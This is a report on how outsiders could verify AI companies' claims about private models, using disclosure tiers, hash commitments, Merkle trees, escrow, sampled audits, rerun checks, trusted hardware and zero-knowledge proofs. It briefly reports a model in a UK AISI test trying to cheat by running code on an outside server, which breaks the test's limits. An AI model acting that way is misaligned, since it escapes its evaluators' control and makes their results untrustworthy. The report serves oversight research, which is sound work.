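- *Public:* the authors publish the prompts, code and grading rules, and the claim gets full credit.
- *Controlled:* publication would be dangerous, so five to seven reviewers see the material in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate. One reviewer is enough when the material isn't hazardous.
- *Restricted:* even confidential review isn't possible. The authors may mention the claim as background, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

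The appendix has an invented paper with one claim in each tier. A refusal rate on a public set of dangerous questions is public, because anyone can rerun the test. A claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts gets controlled review. An observation that 90 days of monitoring found no growing problem with incidents is restricted, so it can't justify releasing the model. This last rule matters most, because a company can now say that its evidence is too dangerous to show and still expect readers to believe the conclusion. The proposal would let companies keep evidence secret, but would treat claims based on it as weaker.

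The penalties range from a request for revision to rejection of papers whose authors used the controlled tier in bad faith. The proposal's weakness is that companies usually announce safety conclusions in their own reports, which no conference reviews. OpenAI also published its mathematics outside conferences, on GitHub. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the prestige of peer review. That is true of the labs' researchers, but less obviously of the people who decide when to launch a product. The confidential panel would also begin with at most five papers a year, which might be enough to test the idea but is far fewer than the safety claims companies make.

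Voluntary disclosure has not been improving on its own. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to withhold some records, but none of these reasons covers everything on the lists.

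A company could expose trade secrets by publishing a detailed description of a scaffold, which could let a rival copy months of engineering, or a raw chain of thought, which may reveal how the company trained its model. A rival would learn almost nothing about the company's methods from the number of failed problems, how the company chose the problems, or how many hours its staff spent helping. A list of the failed problems would show rivals and customers where the model is weak, which might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

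Prompts are a harder case. If OpenAI used the same plain instruction for every problem in October, it has no secret to protect. If the prompts contain ingenious advice that a rival would want to copy, OpenAI has a reason to keep them private, but then the phrase "a single prompt" misleads readers about how much help the model had. In that case, OpenAI shouldn't expect full credit for the model's independence while it withholds the prompts.

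*Rivals could also train on published transcripts.* Worked reasoning from a strong model is valuable training data, and the transcripts behind 372 new results would be an unusually good collection of it. This is a serious objection to publishing full transcripts, but it applies much less to the summaries that AGMAI requested and not at all to counts, costs or dates.

A company could also show a few independent readers, in confidence, the full transcripts for a sample of its results. Suppose OpenAI's description of how it got its results were false for 15% of the 372. If outsiders picked 20 results at random and could recognize a false description from the transcript, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96). With ten results, they would have about an 80% chance. The outsiders have to choose the sample, because the company may choose its most favorable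 results. The ten summaries from October are therefore much weaker evidence than a random ten would have been. A third party could hold the records in escrow to make sure that the company didn't alter them before the readers saw them.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason not to publish some safety tests but a weak reason to withhold most records about mathematics, although a mathematical result can itself break a cipher. Questions about making a pathogen, successful answers to them and working attacks on software can all help criminals, but the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the number of attempts usually can't. Confidential review is the obvious compromise for the dangerous material. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy of April 2026 already provides for giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports, so at least one company considers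 such review feasible. Independent reviewers are hard to find, though, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have worked with the labs. The proposal would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the past five years, which would make the reviewers more independent but even harder to find.

*Cost* depends on what a company has to disclose. Software can log prompts, tokens and times while the model runs, so publishing those costs little, but checking citations is expensive. If a specialist spent four hours on each of the 372 results at $100 an hour, the bill would be about $150,000. The estimate by Leech and colleagues implies that the successful runs cost between $37,000 and $372,000, so checking the citations carefully might cost as much as the computation. OpenAI can afford this, and if it doesn't pay, mathematicians have to do the work for free.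 A small developer or a university group might struggle to pay, which is a reason to keep the compulsory part of any standard short.

Because of these differences, a company's silence is informative mainly when it could have disclosed the material easily and without harm. Suppose a reader gives odds of 4 to 1 that the October prompts were short and generic, and thinks a company would withhold generic prompts 20% of the time and prompts full of expert hints 60% of the time. If the prompts are missing, the odds should fall to 4 to 3, which lowers the probability that they were generic from 80% to about 57%. Missing transcripts should hardly change the odds, because nearly every company would withhold those whether or not it had something to hide.

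### Should companies stop testing private models on open problems?

AGMAI offered its list as a second choice, after asking labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI declined that request, arguing in its October announcement that it has to evaluate internal models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly.

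The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) replied the next day that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the advice it claimed to follow. The association called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Capucci (2026), a mathematician, was milder on the social network Mathstodon. He liked the request to stop and thought labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

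One good argument for the request applies whether or not AI is good for mathematics. If everyone has the same model, a skeptic can test it on ten new problems in an afternoon, and most of the disclosures on AGMAI's list become less important. People who lose an open problem to the model, such as a graduate student who loses her thesis topic, would also at least be able to use it, which they may not be allowed to do now.

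Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more welcoming of answers from AI. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) argues that people can deepen their understanding of mathematics even as interesting results depend less on them. Litt also thinks understanding could stall, but he blames that risk on the design of academic institutions, not on machines that can prove theorems. On this view, mathematicians should want the answers to their questions and then change how they train and reward people. Even if a model is private, everyone can study its proof once the proof is public.

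In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and reached a similar position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry, repositories for AI-generated results and less credit for being first to prove a theorem when an AI tool could have proved it with little work. Since some participants came from industry, their preference for partnership over a halt is unsurprising. But the recommendation about credit would help with the student's problem whichever company solved it.

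A halt to private testing would also protect open problems less than its supporters hope. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes that anyone can now paste a published conjecture into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. He calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". If OpenAI had not tested its model on the 4,000 problems in October, its customers could have tried them as soon as the model went on sale. The halt would have given mathematicians a delay and fairer access, but wouldn't have kept the problems open for long.

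It would also have drawbacks outside mathematics. A company that avoids hard problems before release will know less about the model it is about to sell. This matters for safety because skill at long, difficult reasoning may carry over to dangerous work, such as finding flaws in software. Companies could avoid much of this problem by testing private models on problems that people have solved but not published, as First Proof does with public models. Such problems are scarce, and they are a poorer test of whether a model can do something no human has done, but a company could still learn a good deal about its model from them without taking anyone's open problem.

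Once a private model has solved an open problem, withholding the proof until the model's release would be worse than announcing it, because people would keep working on a question that had already been answered. AGMAI accepts this, so it asks labs to stop testing private models on open problems but to promptly publish any results they already have.

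## Can records be locked away now and checked later?

An AI company could keep its transcripts private but publish a *hash commitment*, a short fingerprint of a file that later shows whether anyone has changed the file. First Proof's organizers did something similar when they posted the answers in encrypted form about a week before releasing them.

### Fingerprints before and after the runs

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint. If OpenAI had published the fingerprint of its problem list before the runs behind the October 2026 release, and the list itself afterwards, anyone could have hashed the list and confirmed that it had not changed.

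According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment needs two properties. It must be *binding*, so that the company can't feasibly open one commitment to two different files, and *hiding*, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file. A bare hash doesn't always hide. If the file contains only the number of problems tried, a reader can hash every number up to 10,000 and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random string to the file before hashing it:

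commitment = hash(random string + file)

It keeps the string secret until it opens the commitment.

Before the runs, the company would commit to the problem list, the prompts and scaffold, the limits on attempts and compute, the model's weights, and the grading rules. Each item needs its own fingerprint, because the company will want to publish the grading rules but keep the weights secret. Committing to the weights prevents the company from substituting a different model when someone checks the results later.

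The company should post these fingerprints somewhere it can't edit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a public log to which people can only add entries, with timestamps from a trusted authority. After the runs, the company should also post a fingerprint of every transcript, including the failures.

### One value for 4,000 transcripts

A *Merkle tree* lets the company commit to all the transcripts with a single published value. Suppose it has one transcript for each of the roughly 4,000 problems in the October release. It hashes each transcript, joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the *root*, is left. If it adds 96 blank entries to bring the total to 4,096, or 2¹², this takes 12 rounds:

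4,096 → 2,048 → 1,024 → 512 → … → 2 → 1

The company publishes the root. To prove later that a transcript belongs to the tree, it gives an inspector the transcript and 12 fingerprints, one from each level. The inspector hashes the transcript, joins the result to the first fingerprint and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining fingerprint. If the final result equals the published root, the transcript is the one the company committed to. The 12 fingerprints take up 384 bytes, and the other transcripts stay private. With ten attempts per problem, there would be 40,000 transcripts, and the proof would need 16 fingerprints.

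This takes very little computation. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) reports building such trees for up to 50,000 records on an ordinary laptop. Those records were short, but one computer could hash the text of the whole October evaluation in about an hour, even at the top estimate of 80 billion tokens, or about 320 gigabytes. The method is also well tested. *Right to History* (2026) describes how Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates that identify websites. It also cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

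### What the commitment leaves open

A commitment shows that nobody altered a record after the company published the fingerprint, but not that the record was honest or complete at that point. A company could delete an expert's hint from a transcript on Monday and commit to the edited version on Tuesday, and every hash would match. Signing the records doesn't solve this. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that a signature proves that somebody with a trusted key signed a statement, but doesn't prove that the model ran correctly.

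The company could also commit to several versions of the same thing, for example by publishing fingerprints of ten problem lists, and later open only the one on which its model did best. To prevent this, it has to announce in advance how many commitments it is making and what each is for. Readers should be suspicious of any it never opens.

Several measures reduce these problems without removing them. *Committing to the tasks in advance* stops a company from quietly dropping tasks its model failed. This is a kind of preregistration, which Reuel and colleagues leave to separate systems rather than include in their evaluation cards. A company could still try the tasks privately and then commit only to those it knew its model could solve. Outsiders can prevent that by choosing some of the tasks themselves after the company has committed to the weights.

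Numbering the runs makes deletions visible. The software gives each run the next number and logs it when the run starts, before anyone knows whether it will succeed. If each log entry also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can remove an entry without changing every fingerprint after it. But a company could still start runs outside the numbered system.

*Metered compute* might reveal work left out of the records. If the transcripts account for 12,000 hours of computation and the meter on the machines shows 60,000, four-fifths of the work is missing. This works only if the company runs the evaluation on machines that do nothing else, because 48,000 hours could easily go unnoticed in a large lab's ordinary traffic. A bill from an independent cloud provider would be better evidence than the company's own meter.

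*Rerunning sampled steps* on the committed weights tests whether the model would have written the text attributed to it in the transcript, so it is the most direct check for edited transcripts. But none of the four checks would reveal that the company had trained the model on someone's unpublished draft before committing to the weights.

### Who should hold the records?

A fingerprint is useless if the company loses the file, so somebody else should hold a copy. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a network of approved hosts for confidential review of safety evidence, and such a host could also keep transcripts in escrow. A university or a government institute might do this, but an organization that depends on the company's money should not.

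The company could encrypt the records and divide the key among itself, the host and a third party such as a regulator, so that any two of them can decrypt the records. The host then can't leak anything by itself, and the company can't block an inspection by refusing to cooperate. The weights should stay with the company, because stolen weights would do much more harm than a leaked transcript and the host needs only a fingerprint of them.

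*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an alternative in which the records never leave their owner. The owner's software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file, signs the list and sends it to an AI auditor running in secure hardware. Whenever the auditor opens a file, it checks the fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match. One of the auditor's tasks is to judge whether logs of past runs support the results in a paper, which is very close to what readers of a capability claim need. Both sides also sign a fingerprint of the whole session, so neither can later misreport what the auditor saw. A company should find this easier to accept than handing over an archive, but it could still delete its files and accept the embarrassment.

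Some inspections should happen automatically, perhaps within three months of an announcement. If only accusations triggered inspections, inspectors would rarely see an ordinary record and companies would treat every visit as an attack. A complaint, a serious security incident, or a released model that scores far below its announced results should also be able to trigger an inspection. If OpenAI's records on Navier–Stokes had been in escrow, an inspector could have looked into Buckmaster's allegations without either side having to trust the other.

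Inspectors should always be free to publish how many records they requested, how many they received, how many matched their fingerprints, and what they concluded about each claim. The company could ask them to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it should not be able to veto their conclusions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a precedent from the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists. Its badges for research papers distinguish materials that are available, reviewed and validated, and authors can show proprietary materials to reviewers without releasing them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining confidentiality agreements with technical and physical safeguards. The agreement with inspectors should also protect them if they report something the company dislikes.

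Keeping the records for five years would probably cover the model's release and most disputes about priority, and the host could keep them longer if a dispute was still open. The company also has to keep the weights, the software and preferably the same type of chip for as long as the host keeps the transcripts, because inspectors can't rerun a step without them. Storage is not an obstacle, since even the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit in about two terabytes.

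### Checking 60 records instead of 4,000

Inspectors can't read 4,000 long transcripts closely, so they should check a random sample. If 5% of the records are false and inspectors check 60, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A sample of 60 would work nearly as well for 40,000 transcripts as for 4,000. The inspectors must draw the sample after the company has published the root, using random numbers that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery. Otherwise the company could clean up only the records it expected them to read.

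A clean sample is weak evidence against rare falsehoods. If 1% of the 4,000 records are false, 60 random checks have only a 45% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. If only one record is false, 60 checks have a 1.5% chance of finding it. A company that wanted to exaggerate might well falsify only the record of its most famous result, so inspectors should always read the transcripts behind the headline claims, such as the October theorem about the zeta function, and sample the rest at random.

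They should also sample the successes separately. Suppose about 19 of October's 372 successes (5%) had false transcripts. A sample of 60 from all 4,000 records would include only five or six successes on average, and about three times out of four it would include none of the 19. A sample of 60 from the 372 successes would include at least one of the 19 more than 95% of the time.

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every false record they check. If they recognize only half, and 5% of the records are false, their chance of finding at least one in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and they would need about 120 checks to get back to 95%. A well-edited transcript may look natural, so inspectors need a way to test whether the model wrote it.

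### Rerunning the model

An honest company can often fail the obvious test, which is to give the committed model the same prompt and see whether it writes the same text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choices turned off, and produced 80 different outputs. Special software can remove most of this variation if the hardware stays the same, and a company that expected an audit could use it. Otherwise, the checker has to allow for some variation.

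*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by saving a few of the model's internal numbers as it generates text. For every 32 tokens, it packs the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding disturbs least, into 258 bytes. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values. In tests with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. At 258 bytes per 32 tokens, the whole October evaluation would have needed at most about 650 gigabytes of extra records.

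However, this method can't show who wrote a transcript, because matching values show only that the model processed the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a cheaper model could do the writing while the large one only supplied the values. A paragraph written by a mathematician and pasted into the model's reasoning would also pass.

The main method in *DiFR* closes most of this gap by testing the choice of each token. A language model usually chooses its next token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*. A checker who knows the seed can give every possible token a score, made up of the model's own preference and the random number for that token. The model should have chosen the token with the highest score, so the checker calculates

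gap = highest score − score of the token in the transcript

and averages the gap over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly and had a gap of zero. The method detected a model that had been compressed to 4 bits per parameter within 300 tokens, and it added nothing to the cost of the original run. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

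Text produced with the wrong seed, the closest thing in the tests to pasted text, took 100 to 500 tokens to detect, so an average over a long transcript could miss a one-line hint. Inspectors should also look for short stretches where many tokens disagree, which should be very rare in a genuine record. The company also has to commit to the seeds in advance, or it could try thousands and keep the most favorable one.

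Rerunning a sample would be affordable. At the $100 to $1,000 per run that Leech and colleagues estimated for October, 60 transcripts would have cost $6,000 to $60,000 to write. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes, so checking all 60 might cost between $1,200 and $20,000. The main obstacle is access to the weights, which the checker needs. Outsiders therefore can't use either method on a closed model. An inspector working on the company's machines has to be sure that they are running the committed weights.

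### Hardware that attests to what it ran

A *trusted execution environment* could give inspectors that assurance. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of what software it loaded, using a key that the computer's owner can't extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that uses one to test private models. The developer sends encrypted weights, and an auditor sends encrypted questions and grading code. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. Neither side sees what the other sent, so the method could also suit tests whose questions are too dangerous to publish.

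Schnabl and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for running the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU (the type of chip that usually runs AI models), and produced fewer than two tokens per second. Most of the extra cost came from using a general-purpose processor. The sealed environment itself only roughly doubled the cost. They expect a GPU with the same protections could cut the overhead to about five times. But they reported that this protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which a frontier model needs. Newer hardware may have removed that limit.

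Physical security is a harder problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100 chip's protection. This is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in somebody else's guarded building, but an AI company being audited may own the building and have months alone with the chip. Inspectors should therefore prefer hardware in a data center that the company doesn't control.

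### Proofs that reveal nothing else

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company can prove that the committed weights gave a certain output while revealing nothing else about them. The checker doesn't need to see the weights or trust the hardware. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) needed 2,781 seconds for one proof from a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and a long answer needs a proof for every token. They suggested that companies deliver the output first and prove it later, possibly only when somebody challenges it. An escrow audit could work the same way, with proofs for only the sampled steps.

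The cost has since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the length of the text. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

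Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. But it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the next token after the window. It also doesn't check the model's random choices. A three-hour run on a mathematical problem may contain millions of tokens, so FlashProve is still a long way from proving a whole transcript.

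Both systems prove the output of a simplified model that calculates only in whole numbers. In Sable's main test, the simplified model's first choice of token matched the original's about 86% of the time. A company would have to use the simplified model from the start, because it couldn't later prove that its normal model had written an existing transcript. Song (2026) is trying to prove the output of models as companies run them, in *FlashProve-Next*. So far, the full method takes 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has applied only part of it to larger models.

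Other methods take less computation than a full proof but give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes committing to a model's internal calculations with a Merkle tree and then opening randomly chosen parts. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof with an older system. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that, with methods of this kind, the committed calculations can still be wrong outside the part that somebody checks. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer, so the company can't take special care over the answers it will have to prove.

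None of these methods works well for agents that use tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems prove only the model's own calculation, so a dishonest provider could invent what a tool returned. The provider could put the crucial idea into a fake search result, and the proof of the model's next step would still be valid. Agents that search a stored copy of the internet, as OpenAI's did in September, are easier to check than agents on the live internet, because the company can commit to the stored copy before the runs and inspectors can then repeat any search.

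### What works on the largest models now

| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved internal values (Ong and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass to check | The weights |
| Rerun with a known seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | 30 billion | One pass to check | The weights and the seed |
| Trusted hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion | About 48 times an ordinary GPU run | Trust in the chip's maker and in whoever guards it |
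| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time of the run | The proof, which leaks a little about the weights |
| FlashProve (as described by Solberg) | About 400 billion, 16 billion in use per token | One GPU for about 111 tokens per second | The proof |

Rerunning the model is the only one of these methods that could plausibly check a long transcript from a frontier model today. Published tests stop at 70 billion parameters, but the check takes less computing than the original run whatever the model's size, and any company that can run a model can also rerun it. The method still needs an inspector whom the company will let in. FlashProve has worked on a very large model but can't yet handle long transcripts. Trusted hardware has the weakest published results of the three methods, although better chips could change that quickly.

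No AI company appears to have put the transcripts behind a capability claim in escrow or published a fingerprint of them. OpenAI came closest when it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its Navier–Stokes prompts, but it did so privately, after the dispute had begun, and with no earlier commitment to check them against. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, yet Anthropic had redacted key sections and outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings. In commercial services, according to noze, the best evidence a company can now show an auditor is an ordinary log, and Amazon's Bedrock service has logging off by default.

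Publishing a fingerprint requires no inspector, escrow host or special hardware, so companies have little excuse for skipping it. OpenAI could still publish a fingerprint of its October transcripts. This wouldn't rule out edits made in the two months since the release, but it would make any later edits detectable.

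## What evidence would show that a hidden model lacks a dangerous ability?

Even a complete and unaltered record of every run can show only that a model failed the tests it was given. Claiming that the model lacks a dangerous ability also means claiming that nobody could elicit it later with more time, better tools or a cleverer idea than the company's testers had.

A company that concludes its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon might release it with ordinary safeguards or let its staff use it freely. One case where the model did help would refute that conclusion, but outsiders can't search for one if the model is unreleased.

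### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose testers give a model 60 independent attempts at breaking into a practice network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. After n failures in a row, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so they would need about 300 failures to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

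A success rate well below 5% can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a test of 60 attempts has a 55% chance of finding no successes (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55), but someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). A company could therefore test its model in good faith, find nothing, and release it to hackers who would almost certainly succeed if they tried enough times.

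The more attempts a criminal can make and check, the lower the upper bound on the model's success rate needs to be. A hacker can easily check 500 attacks, but someone with 500 sets of instructions for growing a virus, five of them correct, would have to spend weeks in a laboratory on each. A 1% success rate is therefore much less useful for growing a virus than for hacking.

The calculation also assumes that nothing caused all 60 failures at once. If the scaffold cut the model off after ten minutes every time, the 60 failures provide little more evidence than one. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, once ran a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside server and set off a security alert, so a score of zero would have understated its hacking skills. Testers can guard against such accidents by first checking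 that a skilled person can pass the test.

When testers don't find a dangerous ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find it if the model had it. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. If the testers would have found it 90% of the time, their failure to do so should lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If they would have found it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

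### How testing conditions can hide an ability

To judge the testing, readers need to know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, and how many attempts and tokens it was allowed. They also need to know whether anyone fine-tuned it for the task, how human experts do on the same test, and what score the company had set in advance as dangerous. A mistake in any of these can make a capable model look harmless.

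Testing a model with its safeguards on gives weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. A biology test of Fable would partly measure how often those safeguards intervene, and would reveal little about what a criminal could do after getting around them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run hacking tests without the safeguards that released models have.

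Models also refuse some tasks without any added safeguard. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*), and two Claude models often refused to take part. Testers measuring ability would be wrong to count refusals as failures, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

*The version* matters because companies keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot. It had written them by September 23, about seven weeks before the release, so they don't cover any later improvement.

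The tools, attempts and tokens a model is given can greatly change its score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several examples. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's results had been no reason to conclude that it wasn't. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72. On part of another test of AI research skills, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why.

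A model that fails a test with a large token budget might pass with a larger one. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks, its scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), so a failure at that budget is weak evidence that the model would fail at twice the budget. But the simulations could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because no defenders were trying to stop it.

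*Fine-tuning* matters most if somebody steals the weights or the company publishes them. A thief could train the model to stop refusing requests, or train it further on specialist material. The company's own staff can do the same with an unreleased model, so a test without fine-tuning may understate what they could get the model to do.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, informed by consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover most of the details above.

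| Group | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat that the test relates to, results that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version, active safeguards and techniques used to get the model's best performance |
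| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts scored and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would falsify it, forecasts of near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements |

An assessor marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For partial credit, a company must report everything the rubric lists as a minimum. For full credit, it must also report all or most of a longer list. The first five groups of criteria apply to each test separately, and the sixth applies to the report as a whole. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and model graders, so usually no more than 23 apply to one test.

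The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues lets companies leave out details that could help a criminal. A company can still get credit if an independent body, such as AISI, has seen those details and vouches for them in the report. But the standard rates only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a test that is useless but fully described.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped write the standard themselves. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

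In their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partially met by one or more of the companies, so all three could have improved a good deal by copying one another. The reports came out before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, so many other companies' reports would probably have scored lower.

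None of the three companies met any of the other seven criteria, even partially. For example, they didn't provide sample questions or a full account of elicitation, and they didn't name a specific result that would have changed their conclusions. Without an account of elicitation, a reader can't tell whether the testers had a 90% or a 30% chance of finding the ability. If no result would have changed a company's conclusion, its tests were not evidence for that conclusion.

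An example from Reed and colleagues shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models the harder task of identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the o3 report came out, so this looks like an honest mistake.

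A missing baseline can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model looked somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and may have equaled them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the virology test, but the result is much more worrying than a modest gain over earlier models.

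Chaudhury's 2026 audit of developers' claims suggests that incomplete reporting outlasted these three reports.

### From scores to conclusions

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies usually don't explain why their scores mean a model is safe. OpenAI concluded in spring 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its models matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI said scores on the fourth were close to the test's ceiling. It did not explain why these results meant that o3 could not yet give novices that kind of help.

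Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. As Stein-Perlman observed, a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. Anthropic had also decided that one of its biology tests was too easy to rule out danger in an earlier Sonnet, but it no longer mentioned this when it reported on Claude 4.

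Stein-Perlman did not reject every claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and found Google DeepMind's hacking scores low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability. Stein-Perlman also described the examples of tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability as "cherry-picked", so they show how much such tests can underestimate a model but not how often this happens.

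A commenter on the post defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that tests don't require a model to remember and learn over a long project, so a model could beat experts on a test and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. This is a good reason not to treat every high score as proof of danger. But a company has to make this argument and support it, for example by having novices attempt realistic work with and without the model.

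Anthropic has since stopped claiming that its strongest models lack one of these abilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It still judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

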